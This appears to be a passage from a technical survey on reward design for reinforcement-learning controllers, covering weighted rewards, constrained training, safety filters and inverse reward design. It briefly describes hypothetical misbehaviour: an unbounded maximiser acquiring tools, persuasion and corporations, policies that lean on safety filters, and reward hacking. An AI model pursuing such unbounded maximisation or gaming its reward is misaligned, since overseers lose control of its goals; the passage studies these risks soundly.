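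In their other counterexample, two controllers behave identically in every state they reach and differ only in what they would do at 40 °C indoors, a temperature neither reaches. No reward can make one score higher than the other from the usual starting point. Bowling and colleagues reply that the two produce the same outcomes, so a goal defined by outcomes should treat them as equal. An engineer who still worries about 40 °C presumably thinks it could happen, in which case the simulator should include it.

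Abel and colleagues also give efficient algorithms that determine, for a finite environment, whether a suitable reward exists, and construct it if so.

If the goal is one particular policy, the hypothesis is true almost by definition. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) describes a suitable reward, which is +1 whenever the controller does what that policy would do and −1 otherwise. But a designer who could write this reward would already have the controller. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, therefore ask that a reward rank all policies correctly. Training in a complex environment seldom finds the best policy, so the reward has to rank the imperfect ones correctly too.

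### How designers choose the weight

The theorem guarantees that a suitable reward exists for some goals, but it doesn't give the weight a designer should use for a particular building. According to Liebeskind and colleagues, Togashi's 2025 review of reward design for heating and cooling found 68 reward structures in 79 studies, with weights chosen by trial. This weakens the claim that a weight makes the trade-off explicit, since a weight means little without its formula and constants.

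Liebeskind and colleagues state that they divide energy use by a reference of 0.5 kWh per square metre per day. For their 192 m² house, that reference equals a steady 4 kW, so a weight of 1 sets the exchange rate at 4 kWh per degree-hour.

They then swept the weight, training a separate controller at each of twelve values from 0.02 to 2 (0.08 to 8 kWh per degree-hour). At the lowest weights, the best choice was not to heat at all. Energy use changed mainly between weights of about 0.05 and 0.4, and rose much more slowly above that range. They conclude that a single published weight is informative only if the reader knows where it lies relative to this range.

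With a sweep, the designer doesn't need to know the right weight in advance and can choose between measured pairs of energy and excursion. But a sweep takes more computing time. One training run took about ten minutes on a high-end graphics processor, so twelve weights with five repeats each would take around ten hours per algorithm. That excludes the search for good training settings, which Liebeskind and colleagues repeated at every weight.

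*Building2Building* tests whether dividing energy use by a baseline controller's average consumption lets one weight work for many buildings. With its squared comfort term, a weight of 0.5 makes the penalty for using as much energy as the baseline equal to the penalty for staying about 0.7 degrees off target all the time.

The benchmark's developers tried weights of 0, 0.5, 1 and 5 on two types of building. In a medium office, the temperature deviations changed little. In a small office, high weights produced controllers that switched off the heating and cooling. Dividing by a baseline puts total energy use on a common scale, but the energy saved by each further degree of deviation can still differ between buildings. The developers chose 0.5 because it caused no such failure in a small test set of buildings and climates.

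Training may be partly at fault. At a weight of 5, a controller that kept exactly to the target while using as much energy as the baseline would score −5 per step on average. Switching off scores better only if the root-mean-square deviation of the rooms from the target then stays below about 2.2 degrees. If the deviation was larger, a better policy was available and training did not find it.

Subtracting a baseline has a different effect from dividing by a baseline. *A Relearning Approach to Reinforcement Learning for Control of Smart Buildings* (2020) rewards the energy saved relative to the building's previous rule-based controller. If the old controller's consumption doesn't depend on what the new one does, this adds the same amount to every policy's return. That makes the score easier to read but doesn't change the exchange rate between the reward's terms.

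Neither method shows whether one weight suits all conditions. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues warn that weightings transfer poorly, and note that Biemann and colleagues therefore checked their findings under different reward functions and weather. In January 2025, Wang, Mahdavi and colleagues presented a controller whose weights vary with the outdoor temperature. The controller still has a single reward, provided it observes that temperature, but the designer has to choose weights for every temperature.

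### Keeping the objectives apart

Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning would keep energy and excursion as two separate totals and choose between policies by a rule that uses both. In the table of four controllers, no weight selects C, because C beats B only if w is below 1.6 and beats D only if w is above 2.3. C lies in a concave part of the trade-off frontier, where Vamplew and colleagues point out that no linear weighting favours any policy. Yet C is the natural choice for a designer who wants to use as little energy as possible without exceeding 6 degree-hours a day.

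This designer has a thresholded ordering. Policies within the limit rank above those that break it. Policies within the limit are ranked by energy use, lowest first, and the others by how far they exceed the limit. With a limit of 6, the order is C, B, A, D. A lexicographic ordering would compare excursions first and use energy only to break exact ties, giving A, B, C, D.

A large weight can reproduce the lexicographic order for these four. With w = 13, the totals to minimise are 60, 61, 118 and 182. This fails once the designer also considers mixtures. Running A on most days and D on about one day in twelve averages 0.99 degree-hours and 57 kWh. The lexicographic order ranks this mixture above B because its excursion is a hundredth of a degree-hour smaller, even though B uses 9 kWh less. A weighted reward would give the same ranking only with a weight above about 900, and a smaller gap in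 excursion would require a larger weight.

Skalse and Abate prove that if any Markov reward reproduces a ranking of all policies based on several reward totals, then a weighted sum of the separate rewards does too. Thresholded and lexicographic rankings therefore have no equivalent Markov reward, except in degenerate cases such as a limit that every policy meets. Skalse and Abate also prove similar results for risk aversion and for goals about what a controller could have done, such as always being able to return to its starting point.

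A non-linear penalty can partly solve this problem by changing what the total measures. Suppose B runs one degree too cold for one hour, C runs one degree too cold for six hours, and D runs four degrees too cold for three hours. The squared penalties add up to 1, 6 and 48, and C is now the best controller for any weight between 0.33 and 1.6. This works because D's cold hours are severe. If D instead ran one degree too cold for twelve hours, its total would be 12, and again no weight would make C the best controller.

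The designer can also add the day's running total of degree-hours to the controller's observations and subtract 1,000 from the reward when that total passes 6. C then scores best if every day resembles the average. Skalse and Abate's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it compares rewards over the same set of states, and adding the running total enlarges that set.

A limit on the average over many days is harder to reproduce. If the average limit is 6 degree-hours, B ranks above D because D breaks the limit. The ranking changes if each controller is paired with A and a coin toss each morning decides which of the two runs. B with A averages 54 kWh and 0.5 degree-hours, while D with A averages 43 kWh and exactly 6 degree-hours. Both pairs meet the limit, so the pair with D ranks higher because it uses less energy. This reversal violates independence, so no reward can represent the preference.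 Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that limits on expected totals can violate both independence and continuity.

Defenders of the single reward can answer that these orderings are less attractive than they look. Few people who ask for safety first would use an extra 9 kWh a day to avoid a hundredth of a degree-hour. A limit on the average allows D to be run on half the days, leaving the house badly cold, as long as running A on the others makes up for it. The case for C also weakens if only averages matter, because running B on six days out of eleven and D on the other five averages the same 6 degree-hours as C but uses 38 kWh instead of 40. However, at w = 2 the reward rates B, D and every mixture of them equally, so it can't pick out the right proportion.

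Vamplew and colleagues also argue that a controller trained on one number has no basis for adjusting when the designer's priorities change, because it has no separate estimates of energy and excursion. Multi-objective methods can learn policies for many possible priorities at once, so people can select one, review its results and then select another. A designer who keeps all the controllers from a sweep gets much of this benefit, but only for the weights in the sweep, and still lacks policies like C.

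They also argue from biology that the relative weights of an animal's drives keep changing, because its brain values food more when it is hungry. A single reward can accommodate such changes if it uses a weight that depends on observed conditions, like that of Wang and colleagues.

### Goals where enough is enough

Another objection is that maximisation has no natural stopping point. Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that earns +1 for every round pebble it collects, and suggest that it might learn to use tools, persuade people and even build a corporation to collect more. Vamplew and colleagues find the example alarming, and note that AI safety researchers have argued for satisficing, or aiming for a good enough result instead of the highest possible one.

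The band penalty already works this way, because it is zero everywhere inside the band, but the energy charge counts the last kilowatt-hour saved as much as the first, which is why a low weight favours D. A designer could charge only for energy above a budget of, say, 45 kWh a day. The charges for A, B, C and D are then 15, 3, 0 and 0. D now loses to C at any positive weight, because the energy it saves by keeping the house colder no longer reduces its charge. C is best for weights below 0.6, and B for weights from 0.6 to 12. The drawback is that a controller that kept the house just as warm on 35 kWh would score no higher than one that used 45.

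Limiting the comfort term instead can weaken the incentive to correct large errors. *A Relearning Approach to Reinforcement Learning for Control of Smart Buildings* bounds its comfort reward by adding 1 to a denominator. In the simplest formula of this kind, 1/(1 + d), where d is the distance from the target in degrees, the first degree of error lowers the reward by 0.5 and the sixth by only 0.024. A controller that is six degrees off therefore gains almost nothing by moving one degree closer. For a safe band, it makes more sense to cap the reward for saving and let the penalty for leaving the band keep growing.

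## The view that safety limits should be kept out of the reward

A landlord may know exactly how many cold hours the lease allows but not how many kilowatt-hours it is worth using to avoid one, which a weighted reward would have to specify. Designers in that position can keep the limit out of the reward. Some make it a constraint on training, which then searches for the highest-reward policy that meets the limit. Others put a safety filter between the controller and the equipment to block dangerous actions, whatever the policy has learned.

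### Training under a stated limit

The usual mathematical model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, consists of a set of situations, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one situation to another, a reward for each step and a discount factor. Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* covers the version with limits, which adds a cost for each step and a budget for the expected total cost. In a heated room, the reward could be the negative of the energy used and the cost could be the degree-hours below the safe band. The problem is then to minimise expected energy use E while keeping the expected excursion X at or below a budget b.

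Most training methods for this problem start from the Lagrangian, which combines the two quantities:

L = E + λ·(X − b)

Here λ is the Lagrange multiplier, which can't be negative. The training procedure changes the policy to make L smaller and changes λ to make L larger. If the excursion is over budget, a larger λ makes L larger, so the weight on excursions rises. If the excursion is under budget, λ falls, and the policy can concentrate on saving energy. The update is

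new λ = max(0, λ + η·(X − b))

where the step size η sets how fast the weight moves.

In the example of the heated room whose temperature varies unpredictably, the best policy under a penalty of λ per degree-hour leaves the room too cold for a fraction 0.1/λ of the time. If it is half a degree too cold on average during those hours, the daily excursion is 24 × 0.1/λ × 0.5, or 1.2/λ degree-hours. The designer allows 0.6 degree-hours a day, starts λ at 1 and sets η to 2.

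| | λ (kWh per degree-hour) | Hours too cold per day | Degree-hours per day | Excess over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 2.4 | 1.20 | +0.60 |
| After one update | 2.20 | 1.1 | 0.55 | −0.05 |
| After two updates | 2.09 | 1.1 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| After three updates | 2.04 | 1.2 | 0.59 | −0.01 |

The first update adds 2 × 0.60 to the weight, which overshoots slightly, and the next two bring it back down. The weight settles at 2, where the excursion is exactly 0.6. The table assumes that the policy adapts fully between updates, but in practice the procedure usually alternates small changes to the policy with small changes to λ.

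At every stage the policy trains on an ordinary weighted reward, with λ as the weight. The final λ is also an exchange rate. If it is 2, tightening the limit slightly raises energy use at a rate of 2 kWh per degree-hour. So a designer who starts from a limit still ends up with an exchange rate, but learns it from training instead of choosing it beforehand.

The method needs little new software. The ICLR Blogposts article *Adaptive Reward Penalty in Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes how to add it to PPO, a standard algorithm, by recording the cost at each step, subtracting λ times that cost from the reward and updating λ after each batch of episodes. Deployments outside simulators are harder to find, although *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) identifies one that explicitly used Lagrangian training.

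### The case against a fixed weight

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that a fixed weight is often the wrong default when a requirement is non-negotiable. They write about deep learning in general and give three reasons.

One is that the weighted problem and the constrained problem can have different answers. In their example, the designer chooses x between 0 and π/2 to minimise cos x while keeping sin x at or below a limit. In heating terms, cos x could represent energy use and sin x the excursion. A larger x saves energy but worsens the excursion, so the best choice is the largest x the limit permits. With a limit of 0.5, that is x = π/6, where energy use is 0.866.

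If a weight c replaces the limit, the designer minimises cos x + c·sin x. These are the totals for three weights:

| x | Energy, cos x | Excursion, sin x | Total, c = 0.577 | Total, c = 1 | Total, c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| π/6 | 0.866 | 0.5 | 1.155 | 1.366 | 1.866 |
| π/2 | 0 | 1 | 0.577 | 1 | 2 |

The correct answer, π/6, never has the lowest total. For any weight c, the second derivative of the total is −cos x − c·sin x, which is negative between 0 and π/2. The curve therefore bends downward throughout, so its lowest point must be at one end. When c is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where the excursion is twice the limit. When c is above 1, the minimum is at 0, where there is no excursion but energy use is at its maximum. When c = 1, the two ends tie.

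Using this limit's Lagrange multiplier, 0.577, as a fixed weight doesn't help. At that weight the slope of the total is zero at π/6, and because the curve bends downward, π/6 has the highest total of any x. Similarly, no weight selects controller C from the earlier table of four house controllers, even though it is the cheapest that stays within 6 degree-hours a day.

The weight in the cosine example applies to the whole excursion, including the half that the limit allows. If the weight applies only to the excess, the total cos x + c·max(0, sin x − 0.5) is instead lowest at π/6 for every c above 1.73. Ramirez and colleagues explicitly exempt penalties on violations from their criticism, so whether it applies to a band penalty depends on the requirement. If the requirement is that the room never fall below 20 °C, the band penalty applies only to violations, and a large enough weight can enforce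 the rule exactly. If the requirement is at most 6 degree-hours a day, the same penalty counts the first permitted degree-hour as much as the first forbidden one, and the criticism applies.

Their next reason is that finding a suitable weight takes repeated training runs. They trained a small image classifier that had to switch off at least half of its connections. They needed seven complete runs to find a fixed weight that came within one percentage point of the target, whereas a constrained method can reach such a target in one. The wrong weights did little harm in this case, since training accuracy was between 99.96% and 100% in all seven runs, even when the network kept only a quarter of its connections.

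The damage was greater in a second experiment, where a simple classifier had to assign one class an average probability of at least 70%. Ramirez and colleagues tried 20 values between 0 and 100, first as fixed weights and then as step sizes for the multiplier. No fixed weight gave 70%. A weight of 1 gave 54%, and the next value, 2.15, overshot to 75% and cut accuracy to 74%. With an adjustable multiplier, 15 of the 20 step sizes gave 70% and an accuracy of 84%. The multiplier settled at 1.83, and the researchers accept that a finer search between 1 and 2.15 might well find a fixed weight that works. Adjusting the multiplier lengthened each run by about 5% in this experiment and under 2% in the other.

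They explain that a poor weight changes the problem being solved, whereas a poor step size only slows the solution. The effect of a given weight also depends on the details of the training. ICLR Blogposts reproduced an experiment by Tessler and colleagues in which a simulated robot must run while limiting the torque of its motors. In the original, a weight of 0.1 on torque was enough to reduce the reward to −0.4. In the reproduction, which used a different learning algorithm, the robot still earned about 1,500 with a weight of 1. At weights of 10 and 100, it met the limit by standing still.

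The remaining reason is accountability. Lowering a weight from 0.5 to 0.4 can pass for routine tuning even if it lets a house get colder, whereas raising a limit from 1 to 3 degree-hours a day openly relaxes the requirement. Occupants can dispute a written weight, as defenders of the weighted reward say, but they can dispute a limit in degree-hours more easily and check with a thermometer whether it is met.

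Ramirez and colleagues limit their claim to real requirements. They accept that a weight may better describe a preference, or one objective among several, because a hard limit would impose a sharper cutoff than the problem has. Much of building control is like this. Nobody is harmed at 19.8 °C, so it makes little sense to treat 20 °C as a hard limit. A constraint is better suited to a minimum blood glucose or the highest pressure that a balloon's envelope can withstand.

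They also respond to three practical objections. The first is that a fixed weight works with ordinary training software and is often good enough after moderate tuning. They reply that an acceptable trade-off is not the same as meeting the limit. The second is that constrained training can be unstable, which they see as a reason to improve the methods. The third is that a policy that meets its limit on the training data may break it on new data. They answer that a penalty is no better, which is true but leaves the problem unsolved. In the heated room, λ stops adjusting when training ends. A policy that averaged 0.6 degree-hours a day in mild simulated winters could exceed the limit in a harsh one, and nothing in the policy would correct it.

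Liebeskind and colleagues have compared a penalty with a constraint on a heat pump, but none of their experiments trains a controller by trial and error. Trial and error makes the multiplier harder to set, because the procedure has to estimate the excursion from a limited number of episodes, each with different weather.

### What a limit on an average permits

The budget in a constrained Markov decision process limits an expected total, so many good days can offset a terrible one. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) object in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that such a limit can "permit rare but catastrophic failures".

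In the heated room, suppose it is 0 °C outdoors and the limit is an average of 1 degree-hour a day. A controller can meet the limit by always holding the room about 0.04 degrees below the floor, which nobody would notice. It can also turn the heater off for a whole day, let the room fall to about 2 °C and then reheat it at full power. That adds up to about 350 degree-hours, so the limit allows it roughly once a year. Each degree-hour saves 0.1 kWh in either case, so the two strategies use the same energy over the year. They are therefore equally good solutions to the constrained problem, even though only the first is harmless.

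A different cost function can rule out the bad day. Squaring the shortfall, for example, makes deep excursions use up the budget much faster. Researchers have also capped the expected cost at every step, or limited the average cost over the worst few per cent of outcomes (conditional value-at-risk). With these changes, a disaster has to be rarer or smaller to fit within the limit, but it can still happen.

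A second difficulty arises when no policy can meet the limit. Suppose the limit is 0.6 degree-hours a day, but the heater is so weak that even the best policy leaves 0.8. With a step size of 2, each update adds at least 0.4 to λ, so after 100 updates it has risen by at least 40. The energy term then hardly counts, and the controller heats at full power whenever that might reduce the excursion slightly. If a cold spell in the training data caused the rise, λ stays high after the cold spell ends. Even a day without any excursion lowers λ by only 1.2, so undoing a rise of 40 takes at least 34 updates. Ramirez and colleagues note that a multiplier that keeps growing is a useful sign that the limit is impossible to meet, provided the designer notices it.

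Training can also swing back and forth. Take house controllers A to D again, with a limit of 6 degree-hours and a step size of 0.25:

- At λ = 0, controller D wins, with 12 degree-hours. It is 6 over the limit, so λ rises to 1.5.
- The same controller still wins, and λ rises to 3.
- Controller B now wins, with 1 degree-hour. It is 5 under the limit, so λ falls to 1.75, and D wins again.

The multiplier keeps moving around 2, and the policy switches between keeping the house too cold and keeping it warmer than the limit requires. The average over many updates is close to 6 degree-hours, but no single policy is close to that figure. A designer who stops training at an arbitrary moment therefore gets one extreme or the other, and never controller C, which meets the limit exactly.

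The cosine example has the same problem. With the plain update, Ramirez and colleagues found that x either oscillated around the answer or stopped at one end. They fixed this by making the weight depend on the current violation as well as the accumulated total, as in a proportional–integral controller. With enough of this damping, training reached the correct x at all eight limits they report, from 0.1 to 0.8. The damped update is equivalent to a method that adds a squared penalty on violations to the Lagrangian, so constrained training succeeded here because it included a kind of penalty that they exempt from their criticism.

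### How a safety filter works

A limit applied during training affects what a policy learns, but it doesn't stop the policy from taking a bad action on a particular night. A safety filter checks the forecast consequences of each action the policy proposes and changes the action if necessary.

The filter has to act before the quantity reaches its limit, because equipment takes time to respond. Suppose a room has a hard lower limit of 18 °C. Its underfloor heating takes an hour to have any effect, and the room loses half a degree in that hour. At 18.4 °C the room is within the limit, but it will fall to 17.9 °C even if the heating comes on at once. The filter therefore has to keep the room in a smaller range, starting at 18.5 °C, from which some sequence of actions can always avoid a violation. Control engineers call this range a safe set.

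Every ten minutes the filter goes through the following steps:

1. The policy proposes an action, such as leaving the heating off.
2. The filter predicts the temperature if the equipment takes that action for ten minutes and then switches to a fallback, which here is full heating.
3. If the predicted temperature never falls below 18 °C, the filter passes the action on unchanged.
4. Otherwise it substitutes a safe action.

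At 18.60 °C, leaving the heating off for ten minutes and then using the fallback gives a minimum of 18.02 °C, so the filter allows it. At 18.55 °C the minimum would be 17.97 °C, so the filter turns on the heating. Some filters look for a smaller correction before using the fallback. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), a study of competing robots, the filter searches for the safe action closest to the one the robot proposed, and uses the fallback only if it finds none.

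A filter depends on its forecast, which in the example requires estimates of how fast the room cools and how long the heating takes, plus a margin for an open window. The filter also needs a fallback that works from every point in the safe set, and the system must start inside that set. If the heater breaks or the night is colder than the designer assumed, the filter may have no safe action left.

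Oh and colleagues prove that a perfect filter does not reduce performance in the long run compared with the best policy that never fails, although many engineers expect it to because it forbids some actions. They call a filter perfect if it blocks every action that would leave the largest possible safe set, and no others. To the learner, such a filter is part of the environment, because proposing an unsafe action has the same effect as proposing its safe replacement. An algorithm that would find the best policy in an ordinary environment will therefore find the best safe policy when the filter is in place.

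They tested the idea on a simulated three-wheeled car that had to reach a goal or follow a circle without hitting walls or pillars. One filter simulated the fallback at each step, as in the heating example, and had no violations in five training runs of each task. Another used a neural network to estimate whether an action was safe. It allowed some violations, but fewer than either of the two methods without a filter. The car scored at least as well with the filters as without them. Constrained policy optimisation, a method that trains under a limit on the expected total, had the most violations on one task and the second most on the other.

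The car is safe once it stops, so the filter only has to confirm that it can stop in time. Many systems lack this advantage. A balloon can't stop, and an unheated room continues to cool. Computing the safe set exactly is also impractical with more than about six continuous variables, according to Oh and colleagues, whereas a controller for eight zones may observe 84. For most buildings and balloons, the designer has to accept an approximate filter, which the theorem doesn't cover.

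A filter also doesn't set the trade-off between energy and comfort. If the reward counts only energy and the filter stops the room from falling below 18 °C, the best policy keeps the room as close to 18 °C as the filter allows. A designer who wants 20 °C for comfort and 18 °C as an absolute minimum still needs a band penalty or a constraint for the 20 °C target.

### Filters and fixed rules in service

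Loon used several layers of protection around its learned balloon controllers. Candido describes the trained network as wrapped in a safety assurance layer. According to the documentation of the Balloon Learning Environment, such a layer in the simulator guards against running out of power, flying too low, and having too much or too little superpressure (the pressure inside the envelope minus the pressure outside). The same documentation describes the protection as partial, with critical failures still possible in extreme conditions.

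*Loon Library* (Alexander, Alvidrez and colleagues, 2021) gives more detail about the real fleet. The steering software ran in data centres, a round trip of several minutes away, so the balloon itself had to react to a sudden loss of altitude. Onboard computers also enforced limits on power use, which software on the ground could adjust. If a balloon lost contact with the ground software, it held its last instructed altitude, avoided excess pressure and kept the battery at or above the last instructed minimum charge. After a set time without contact, for example three hours, it began to descend.

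Other rules governed where balloons could fly. The software calculated a minimum safe altitude from the weather within 100 km. This minimum was 5,000 feet above the highest cloud top, and at least 60,000 feet where satellite data indicated a strong storm. The same rule applied to hand-designed and learned controllers. When a balloon risked entering forbidden airspace, the system gave control to a separate steering program, which flew the balloon to a place where the chance of entering such airspace after 12 hours was below 10%. Alexander and colleagues report an excellent record of avoiding these areas but say they could not guarantee this because wind forecasts were poor. Storms could also form directly below a balloon, which could then only climb, so it could not always stay above the minimum altitude.

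*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes an AI system that controls cooling in Google's data centres. Every five minutes, the system reads thousands of sensors, and neural networks predict the energy use and temperatures that different actions would produce. The system discards actions whose effects are uncertain and, from the rest, selects those that minimise energy use within limits set by the operators. The data centre's local control system checks these instructions against its own limits before carrying them out. If the AI system breaks a limit, control passes automatically to a neutral state, and operators can switch back to the older rules at any time.

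Gamble and Gao say they deliberately restricted the system to a narrow operating range, giving up some energy savings. It still improved cooling efficiency by 12% at launch and by about 30% nine months later, compared with the period before launch. They planned to widen the range as the technology matured. Restricting the range involved a judgement about how much saving to give up for safety, though that judgement was not expressed as a weight in a reward. It is unclear whether the system used reinforcement learning. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* says it did, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that it may have used predictive control, which plans with a model of the equipment.

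A later project by DeepMind, Google and the building company Trane did use reinforcement learning to control cooling plants, in live experiments at two commercial sites. Mankowitz (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, reports energy savings of about 9% and 13% and lists satisfying constraints as one of the main challenges. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, the project distinguished limits on actions from limits on future sensor readings. A controller can guarantee that it never requests water colder than a given temperature, but it can only predict whether a room will stay comfortable. The learned controller kept to the comfort limits about as often as Trane's existing one, so it apparently saved energy without making the buildings less comfortable.

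Building researchers often get some protection from how they connect the learned controller. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe a common arrangement in which the learned controller chooses temperature setpoints and the existing control loops still operate the valves and fans. The controllers that Ziadi and colleagues trained work this way. They can choose heating setpoints only from 15 to 23 °C and cooling setpoints only from 23 to 30 °C, so they can never heat and cool a zone at the same time. These ranges don't guarantee a comfortable room, because the room may not reach even a sensible setpoint on a hot day.

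Ziadi and colleagues therefore tried to certify a controller before installation. They recorded the temperatures it produced over a simulated year and estimated how strongly the next temperature depends on the present situation, the weather and the controller's action. From this they calculated that the temperature in an unrecorded situation would differ from a recorded one by at most about 1 °C. If every recorded temperature is at least that far inside the band of 20 to 26 °C, the temperatures in similar situations should stay inside it too.

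The certificate has three weaknesses. It relies on estimates of the building's behaviour from limited simulated data. Its proof requires every recorded temperature to lie between about 21 and 25 °C, but the evidence given is a chart of temperatures between 20 and 26 °C. And it doesn't apply to the PPO controller whose annual energy use Ziadi and colleagues published, which often had a zone outside the band. To get a controller that passed, they had to train another one with an energy weight of only 0.01, and they don't report its energy use. So although the safety check was separate from the reward, passing it still depended on the energy weight in the reward.

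### Controllers that rely on the filter

A designer can train a policy with the filter in place or add the filter afterwards. Adding it afterwards can cause problems because the policy was trained without the filter's corrections. In the room with underfloor heating, such a policy might propose turning the heating off every time the room approaches 18.5 °C. The filter would repeatedly override it, and the heating would switch between off and full power, which engineers call chattering. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) reports that adding a filter only after training often makes a controller perform worse and less reliably. In its simulations and flights with a small drone, training with the filter improved performance.

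However, a policy trained with the filter may not learn to act safely without it. In the environment that Oh and colleagues analyse, the reward depends on the action that the equipment carries out, after any correction. At 18.55 °C, proposing no heat and proposing full heat both result in full heat and earn the same reward, so the policy has no reason to learn which proposal is safe. It may come to propose dangerous actions routinely, which would put the room at risk if someone removed the filter or a faulty thermometer made the filter's forecast wrong. Oh and colleagues therefore guarantee safety only for the policy and filter together, and tell designers to install the policy with the filter used in training.

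How far a policy relies on its filter depends on how much the corrections reduce its reward. If full heating uses much more energy than gentle heating an hour earlier, the policy gets more reward by warming the room before the filter intervenes. *Turning Safety into Competence* describes this as learning to cooperate with the filter, and its robots learned to avoid unnecessary corrections. If a correction barely reduces the reward, the policy has little reason to avoid it. That could be why Loon's learned controller, Perciatelli44, so often broke the battery safety limit in Pasetsky and colleagues' simulations, but it may also have simply learned to manage its battery badly.

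A designer can discourage this reliance by subtracting a small amount from the reward for each correction. The policy then gets a higher reward for proposing safe actions itself, even where the correction would use no extra energy. But the designer must set the size of the deduction relative to the energy term, because the policy will keep relying on the filter if the deduction is too small and will stay so far from the limit that it wastes energy if the deduction is too large.

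## The view that the written reward is only evidence of the goal

Constraints and safety filters, like weighted rewards, protect only against dangers the designer thought of. A designer who never considered a balloon's battery running flat won't have written a penalty or a limit for it. Some researchers therefore argue that a controller should treat the written reward as evidence of the goal, not as a full statement of it. Designers write a reward with particular situations in mind and adjust it until the controller behaves well in them. On this view, the reward is good evidence of what they want in those situations but poor evidence elsewhere.

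### Working back from the reward to the goal

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) turned this idea into a calculation in *Inverse Reward Design*. They assume that a designer is likely to choose a proxy reward if it leads to behaviour that serves the true goal well in the setting used for design. The calculation works backwards from the chosen reward to the goals that would have made it a sensible choice.

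Suppose a designer develops a balloon controller on simulated two-day flights in midsummer, when the nights are so short that the battery never runs flat. Each kWh used lowers the reward by 1. The designer has to choose two weights: a, the penalty for each hour outside the 50 km radius, and b, the penalty for each hour with a flat battery. The balloon has two possible plans:

| Summer plan | Hours outside | Energy (kWh) | Hours with flat battery |
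|---|---|---|---|
| Steer all night | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Drift at night | 8 | 1 | 0 |

The designer writes a = 1 and b = 0. Steering then has a total penalty of 6 and drifting 9, so the balloon steers, as the designer hoped. The inference goes as follows:

1. List the goals the designer might have. Here the true a could be 0.1 or 1 and the true b could be 0 or 10, and all four combinations start out equally likely.
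2. Find what the written reward makes the controller do in the design setting. It steers.
3. Score that behaviour under each possible goal. If the true a is 1, steering is better than drifting by 3. If it is 0.1, steering is worse by 2.4.
4. Calculate how likely a designer with each goal would be to write a reward that leads to steering. With two plans, this is 1/(1 + e^(−β·advantage)), where β measures how reliable the designer is. With β = 1, it is 95% if the true a is 1 and 8% if it is 0.1.
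5. Update the probabilities with Bayes' rule. The probability that the true a is 1 rises from 50% to 92%. The probability that the true b is 10 stays at 50%, because the battery never ran flat under either plan.

The designer wrote b = 0, but b = 10 would have produced the same summer flights, so the zero is not evidence that a flat battery is harmless.

For any number of behaviours, the formula is

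P(w | written reward) ∝ P(w) · exp(β · w·φ) / Z(w)

Here w is a candidate set of weights, and w·φ is the average total reward that those weights give to the behaviour seen in the design setting. Z(w) sums the same exponential over every reward the designer could have written. Computing Z(w) exactly is impractical because it would require solving a planning problem for each alternative reward, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it.

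The uncertainty about b matters when the balloon flies in winter. The penalties below assume that a is 1:

| Winter plan | Hours outside | Energy (kWh) | Hours with flat battery | Penalty if b = 0 | Penalty if b = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steer all night | 2 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 36 |
| Rest after midnight | 5 | 2 | 0 | 7 | 7 |

A controller that takes the written reward literally steers all night and drains the battery. A cautious planner compares the worst cases, 36 and 7, and rests after midnight.

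Averaging over the possible goals gives weaker protection, because it amounts to planning with the average weights. If b = 10 had a prior probability of 1%, the average b would be 0.1. Three hours with a flat battery would then add only 0.3 to the penalty, and the balloon would steer all night.

A weakness of worst-case planning is that its choice depends on how the formula counts each quantity. Suppose the reward adds b for each hour with a charged battery, instead of subtracting b for each hour with a flat one. The preferences are the same, but the worst case for both plans is now b = 0, where steering scores −6 and resting −7, so the worst-case planner steers and drains the battery. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues fix this by measuring each quantity relative to a reference. The reference that worked best in their tests was the average behaviour in the design setting, which in this example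 is a battery that stays charged for all 48 hours.

They tested the method in a grid world where a robot has to reach a target and keep off the grass. The design map had no lava, but 5% of the test map was lava, which the written reward didn't penalise. The cautious robot entered the lava less often than one that took the reward literally. It also did better when the designer had built no lava detector and the robot relied on only 50 raw sensor readings. Both robots did worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target.

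In another version, two sensors agreed about every square of the design map but disagreed about some squares of the test map. The cautious robot went to a target that both sensors recognised. A building controller with two thermometers could use the same reasoning if one of them started to read too high.

### Learning from people's comparisons

A designer can also gather new evidence about the goal. Occupants may struggle to put a number on a degree-hour but can easily say which of two days they preferred. The usual model of such choices, named after Bradley and Terry, is

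P(X preferred to Y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(R(X) − R(Y))))

where R is the total reward under the person's true goal. Take the earlier house controllers B (48 kWh and 1 degree-hour a day) and C (40 kWh and 6 degree-hours). If a degree-hour is worth 2 kWh to the occupants, the total penalties are 50 and 52, and they should choose B about 88% of the time. If it is worth 1.2 kWh, the totals are 49.2 and 47.2, and they should choose B only 12% of the time. A single vote for B therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the higher exchange rate by about seven. With enough answers, a training procedure can fit a whole neural network as the reward instead of a single weight.

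*Human-in-the-Loop AI for HVAC Management Enhancing Comfort and Energy Efficiency* (2025) describes a more limited use of people's judgement. Occupants' feedback sets the discomfort part of the reward, while the energy part is the wholesale price of the electricity used. Somebody still has to choose the separate weight that balances the two.

### Repairing a written reward

Learning a reward from nothing takes many comparisons and throws away what the designer already knew. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the written reward and learn a correction to add to it:

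repaired reward = written reward + correction

Each round starts by training a controller on the current reward. People then compare records of its behaviour with records from a reference controller, such as an older one or one that imitates a few human demonstrations. A neural network learns a correction to the reward that fits all the comparisons so far.

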